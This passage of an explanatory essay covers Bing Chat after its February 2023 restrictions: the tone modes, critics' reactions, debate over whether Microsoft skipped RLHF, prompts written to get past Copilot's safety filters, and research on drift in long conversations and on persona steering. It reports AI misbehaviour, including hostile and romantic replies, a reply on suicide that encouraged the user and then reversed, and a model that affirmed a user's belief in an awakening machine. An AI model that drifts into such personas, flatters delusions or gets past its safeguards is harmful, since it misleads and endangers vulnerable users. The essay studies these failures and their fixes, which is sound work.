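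His reason for wanting more than one setting appears in the post on hallucinations that Willison quotes, where he wrote "Hallucinations = creativity". The likeliest continuation is sometimes one that no person has written before. That is what the user wants in a bedtime story about a dragon who is afraid of fire, but in an answer about a company's profits last quarter, it is a false number. Microsoft could "clamp down on hallucinations", he said, but the result was "super-boring", a chatbot that keeps answering "I don't know" or only repeats the search results, sometimes incorrectly. In his account, Bing Chat could hardly be both creative and grounded, meaning that its statements had support in its sources.

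The trade-off is real, but less strict than this suggests. Parakhin said that v96 had reduced both refusals and hallucinations, so the team had found some room to improve on both. A system can also adapt to the request. By April Microsoft was describing how Bing detected that a user wanted creative content, for example from a message beginning "write me a". Parakhin added that the chatbot "shouldn't sound so confident" when it was guessing, which would soften the conflict because a guess does less damage when the reader can recognise it as one. The switch was a simpler solution, because users already know whether they want a story or a fact.

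In mid-March Parakhin recommended Balanced for common tasks such as search, Creative for new content and Precise for the most factual answers with the fewest conjectures, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023). Creative was slower, and he thought it probably always would be, because it wrote longer replies and used a larger context. He preferred it himself, but in November he estimated that 60–70% of people used Balanced and about 15% used each of the others, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). Balanced was both the default and the fastest mode, so its lead is weak evidence of which writing style people liked.

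### What Creative mode still refused

Reporters tried the modes as soon as they appeared. Gizmodo's *'Dance, Bing, Dance'* asked for an opinion on bears. Precise replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, and gave some facts. Balanced and Creative both called bears fascinating, and Creative wrote a longer answer that also mentioned the Chicago Bears football team. When asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Creative produced only an outline, while Precise wrote three short paragraphs. These were single attempts, and a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the small differences between modes may be due to chance.

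Bing Chat was still restricted from discussing itself. When the writer asked Creative mode where Sydney had gone, it replied that Sydney was not its name and that it had no feelings about the name's removal because it had no emotions. This was a longer answer than Bloomberg's reporter had got a week earlier. But Bing Chat ended the conversation when the writer asked whether it was having an existential crisis.

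Creative mode had brought back longer replies and a mild opinion about bears, but not the polite, slightly on-edge manner that Parakhin's team had designed for Sydney. In the 2026 interview with Latent Space, he said he had not seen anybody try exactly that since, though he expected it to return at some point. His remark includes Bing, which he ran for another year after the restrictions. Microsoft removed the Creative setting in August 2024, a few months after he left.

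## How outside observers judged the fixes

People who had enjoyed long conversations with Bing Chat, or who had complicated work to do, mostly thought Microsoft had restricted it too much, while those who wanted a better way to search were happier with the restricted version. A few critics cared less about how strict the limits were, because they thought Microsoft had released a badly trained model and was now hiding its faults.

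### Useless, or really good

Tangermann's *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* quotes a tweet by Jacob Aron, news editor of New Scientist, who said Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless". The Reddit users in the article had practical complaints. One got very short answers even when asking for complete ones, and a developer said the limits made it hard to work through a complex coding problem. Ars Technica reported in a headline that fans of the "lobotomized" chatbot weren't happy, but these two users would have had reason to complain even if they had never heard of Sydney.

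TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* called the limits "a bit too brutal" and argued that Microsoft had made Bing boring again by removing the weirdness. It also argued that a poor first experience would discourage the many people trying Bing or a chatbot for the first time from coming back. It added that Microsoft had removed features and then restored some of them within days, so nobody could be sure what the product was. The article gives no usage figures to support these claims. The alternative it implied was a later launch, which was no longer possible by the last week of February.

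Tangermann had little sympathy for Sydney. It had drawn bad publicity, and he thought a tool for finding trustworthy information shouldn't be good at making users believe it had a personality. But he also found that the restrictions had not made Bing Chat more accurate. When he asked whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, Bing Chat wrongly said that it had. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004. Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had made the same mistake earlier in the month, which cost Google $100 billion.

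The restrictions may have made such errors harder to correct. Aron complained that he couldn't correct something he knew to be false. A rule apparently required the chatbot to end any disagreement, which would have stopped people from pointing out mistakes as well as from quarrelling.

Willison gave the most favourable review. He got access around the time of the restrictions and spent a few days with what he called the much-reduced version. "It's really good," he wrote. He found it far more interesting than ChatGPT because it could run searches and combine the results into an answer. As an example, he asked it who would win a debate on AI ethics between him and another blogger, Andy Baio. Bing Chat found their articles, summarised their concerns and guessed that they would agree more than disagree, which he thought was right. It also credited them with a question about human dignity that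 he didn't think either of them had discussed.

Willison's test needed only one turn, so the cap could not affect it. His verdict is good evidence that the restrictions had left the search function intact, but it doesn't contradict the developer who needed a long conversation. Willison was also more worried about invented facts, which none of the February restrictions dealt with, than about hostility.

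### Branwen's argument about training

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had curbed the emotional replies mostly by limiting the length of conversations. Gwern Branwen, who compiled Parakhin's posts, thought this did not fix the underlying problem. In February 2023 he proposed that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had prepared in a hurry, fine-tuning it on sample dialogues, and perhaps on data from its older chatbots, but skipping RLHF.

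The difference between fine-tuning and RLHF matters because the model practises on different conversations in each. In fine-tuning, it learns to continue conversations that somebody has written or selected. The bot in those conversations has nearly always behaved well so far, so the model gets little practice at continuing one in which the bot has just insulted someone. A self-driving car trained only on recordings of careful drivers has a similar weakness, because it has seen almost no examples of getting back from the verge. In RLHF, the model writes its own replies and people judge them, so its mistakes become part of its training.

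Errors then build up, because one strange reply makes the conversation less like anything in the examples, which makes another strange reply more likely. If a hypothetical chatbot has a 1% chance of going wrong in each turn and never recovers, about 5% of conversations have gone wrong by the fifth turn and 26% by the thirtieth. If it instead has a 50% chance of recovering in each later turn, only about 2% of conversations are going wrong at any one time, however long they run.

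On these numbers, a five-turn cap would end most conversations before anything happened, so it would look like a great success, but the model would be just as likely to go wrong and just as unable to recover. Parakhin described closing loopholes one at a time, as users found them. Branwen's objection is that if the model cannot recover from unfamiliar situations, there will always be more loopholes.

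Branwen also blamed web search, which could put almost any text in front of the model in the middle of a conversation. This helps explain the case of Marvin von Hagen, which Parakhin's diagnosis accounts for poorly. When von Hagen asked Bing Chat about himself, it found his tweets about its secret rules, which brought the quarrel into the conversation. Clearing the conversation could not remove the source of the quarrel, because the next search would find the same tweets, along with a growing number of news stories about Sydney.

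### How much of it was a guess

Branwen didn't know which model Microsoft was using when he made the argument, and an anonymous source had told him it wasn't GPT-4. But he was right that it was GPT-4. In mid-March Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who had announced some of the higher turn caps, wrote that preview users had been using "an early version" of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to GeekWire.

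Mehdi's statement did not cover how Microsoft had trained the model. Branwen inferred the lack of RLHF from Sydney's behavior and from a Microsoft presentation that described how the model was prepared but apparently did not mention RLHF. That omission is weak evidence, because a promotional talk can leave out a great deal.

Branwen found stronger support in June 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* judged that early users' experience had proved the warning right. Branwen took the report as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But "further training" could equally mean more fine-tuning, or more RLHF on top of some that Microsoft had already done. The Journal's sources were also people familiar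 with the partnership, which was tense by then, and anyone on OpenAI's side had a reason to remember being cautious.

A New Yorker article later that year, based largely on Microsoft sources, suggested the opposite and listed RLHF as part of the preparation. Those sources had a reason to make the preparation sound thorough.

Parakhin's only direct evidence about RLHF in Bing Chat is his remark that the three modes of the tone selector used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF on Bing Chat by about the beginning of March 2023, but not that the model released on 7 February had been through it. Microsoft would have had to work very fast to prepare separate RLHF models from scratch in three weeks, so the remark suggests that some of this training had begun before the launch. How much of it had reached the first public version is still unknown.

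Sydney's hostile replies are poor evidence that it was trained without RLHF. According to Parakhin, his team made the chatbot edgy on purpose, and RLHF judges who wanted an edgy character could have made it edgier.

The later loosening of the turn cap partly tests whether Microsoft had only hidden the problem. By June 2023 conversations could run to 30 turns, six times the first limit. If the cap alone had kept Sydney out of sight, many users should have met the persona again that summer, but there was apparently no public outcry like the one in February. Something besides the cap must have improved. Branwen could still be right about the cause of the problem, because Microsoft may have spent those months adding the training he thought was missing.

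### Testing on the public

OpenAI's warning is also relevant to Parakhin's statement that the hostile replies surprised his team. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* directly links the warning to the "unhinged" responses that followed. Parakhin may still have been telling the truth about the particular attack, because a general warning that a model needs more training doesn't identify a specific attack. But the warning was a reason to look harder for problems or to release the chatbot to fewer people at first.

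Parakhin argued for learning from real users because they were more inventive than the model his team had set to attack itself. His argument has some merit, since users in February found within days what the team had not noticed in a year of trials.

Microsoft had reason to test Bing Chat with real people, but not with so many at once. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the scale of the release. According to WGBH (2023), he said it was "not a responsible way" to launch something that would interact with so many people. A few thousand testers, with someone reading their complaints, might have found the same faults with much less harm.

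Microsoft had run a smaller trial in India and elsewhere, and Deepa Gupta's complaint from it sat unnoticed on a support forum. Matsakis, writing in Semafor, criticised the company for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from the feedback. She called sharing such information the bare minimum under Microsoft's own principle of transparency. Disclosing the Indian trial might also have led an outsider to look for complaints before the launch. Reporters and bloggers found Gupta's within two weeks of the launch.

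### The persona's return

Users could still draw out a Sydney-like persona in 2023 and 2024. After people posted disturbing replies from Copilot in February 2024, Microsoft said that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts written to get past its safety systems and was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". It also said that it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*).

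One of the users, Colin Fraser, disagreed. Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, had received contradictory answers about suicide, and said there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he got them. Microsoft and Fraser may have meant different things by a trick. A data scientist testing what a chatbot will do isn't using it as Microsoft intended, even if his question is plain, but someone in real distress might ask the same question.

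The reply that Fraser posted began by encouraging him and then reversed itself. No turn cap could have prevented this, because the reversal did not require a long conversation. Microsoft responded by improving its filter for a known type of prompt, the kind of repair that Branwen had criticised a year earlier.

### What later research found about long conversations

Researchers have since measured drift in long conversations, Microsoft's reason for the turn cap, on newer models and under controlled conditions.

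In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce tested whether models do worse when a user explains a task bit by bit. They took 600 instructions from standard tests, including programming problems, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into small pieces. The model either got the whole instruction at once or got at most one piece per turn from a second model playing the user. Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

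When the models received all the pieces in one message as a list, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces was not to blame. The models had lost little of their ability, since their best attempts were only about 16% worse, but their results had become erratic. The gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick with the wrong answer when the user supplied the missing facts.

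This supports part of Parakhin's diagnosis. Laban and Hayashi suggest that long replies confuse a model about which requirements came from the user and which from its own earlier assumptions. That would be a mild form of losing track of who said what, in models with proper speaker labels. They did not test this explanation separately. They also measured whether answers were correct, so the result is not direct evidence about insults or declarations of love.

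This finding weakens Branwen's argument. The 15 models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all had far more training after the first stage than anyone thinks Sydney had, and they still failed to recover from a wrong turn. So a shortage of RLHF can't be the only reason chatbots fail to recover, although it may well explain why Sydney's failures were so hostile.

The number of turns mattered less than Microsoft's cap implied. In a smaller experiment with two models, the loss appeared as soon as the information was spread over two turns, so a limit of five would not have avoided it. When the researchers had the same models translate a document a few sentences at a time, there was no real loss, because the models could handle each new part without going back over the earlier ones. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes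 the loss to the assistant's growing misunderstanding of what the user wants, and recovers much of the lost performance by having a go-between program rewrite the user's messages.

The research supports clearing the conversation fairly well, however. In one variant, the user restated every piece of information in a final message, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77. When it got the same list with no earlier conversation, it scored 91. The leftover text therefore lowered the score by roughly 14 points, and Bing Chat's broom button removed that kind of text.

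Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly. They suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything it has been told, then taking the result to a new conversation. They call this a patch and hope that better models will make it unnecessary. The newest models they tested date from the spring of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 39% figure doesn't describe current ones. That spring, users of Cursor, a programming tool, were already advising one another to start new conversations often. Cursor let a conversation run indefinitely, whereas Microsoft had forced people to start again in 2023.

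### Which subjects cause drift

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied changes of persona, which is closer to what happened with Sydney. They used Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded the numbers inside the model as it wrote. They then compared the average for these characters with the average for the model's normal behaviour to produce a scale, the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position on this scale shows how close the model is to its usual helpful behaviour.

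They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their normal behavior when helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature and self-awareness. No user in these conversations was trying to break the models' rules.

Parakhin's theory of confused speakers does not fit Kevin Roose's conversation well. The conversation combined the two subjects that caused the most drift, strong emotion and the chatbot's own nature.

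The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the scale much better than it predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on its previous position, though the two are hard to separate completely because what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. If the same was true of Bing Chat, long conversations were risky mainly because they gave people time to reach the risky subjects, and the ban on the chatbot discussing itself addressed the cause more directly than the turn cap did.

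Ordinary questions can also bring a model back to its normal range. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a criminal information broker and returned to that range after the user asked for enough practical explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. A single practical question was evidently not enough for Bing Chat, which gave Roose a purely practical reply about garden rakes but went back to talking about love in its next reply.

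Lu and colleagues also tried a remedy that lets the conversation continue. They set a minimum for the model's position on the scale and raised the position to that minimum whenever it fell below. If the minimum is 10 and the model is at 7, the software adds 3 in the direction of normal behaviour and changes nothing else. With Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and other models played the users, so the method may work differently in a commercial product.

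They also replayed a conversation in which a user came to believe they were awakening a conscious machine. The unmodified Qwen had told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the minimum in place, Qwen answered the same messages more cautiously and did not encourage the belief.
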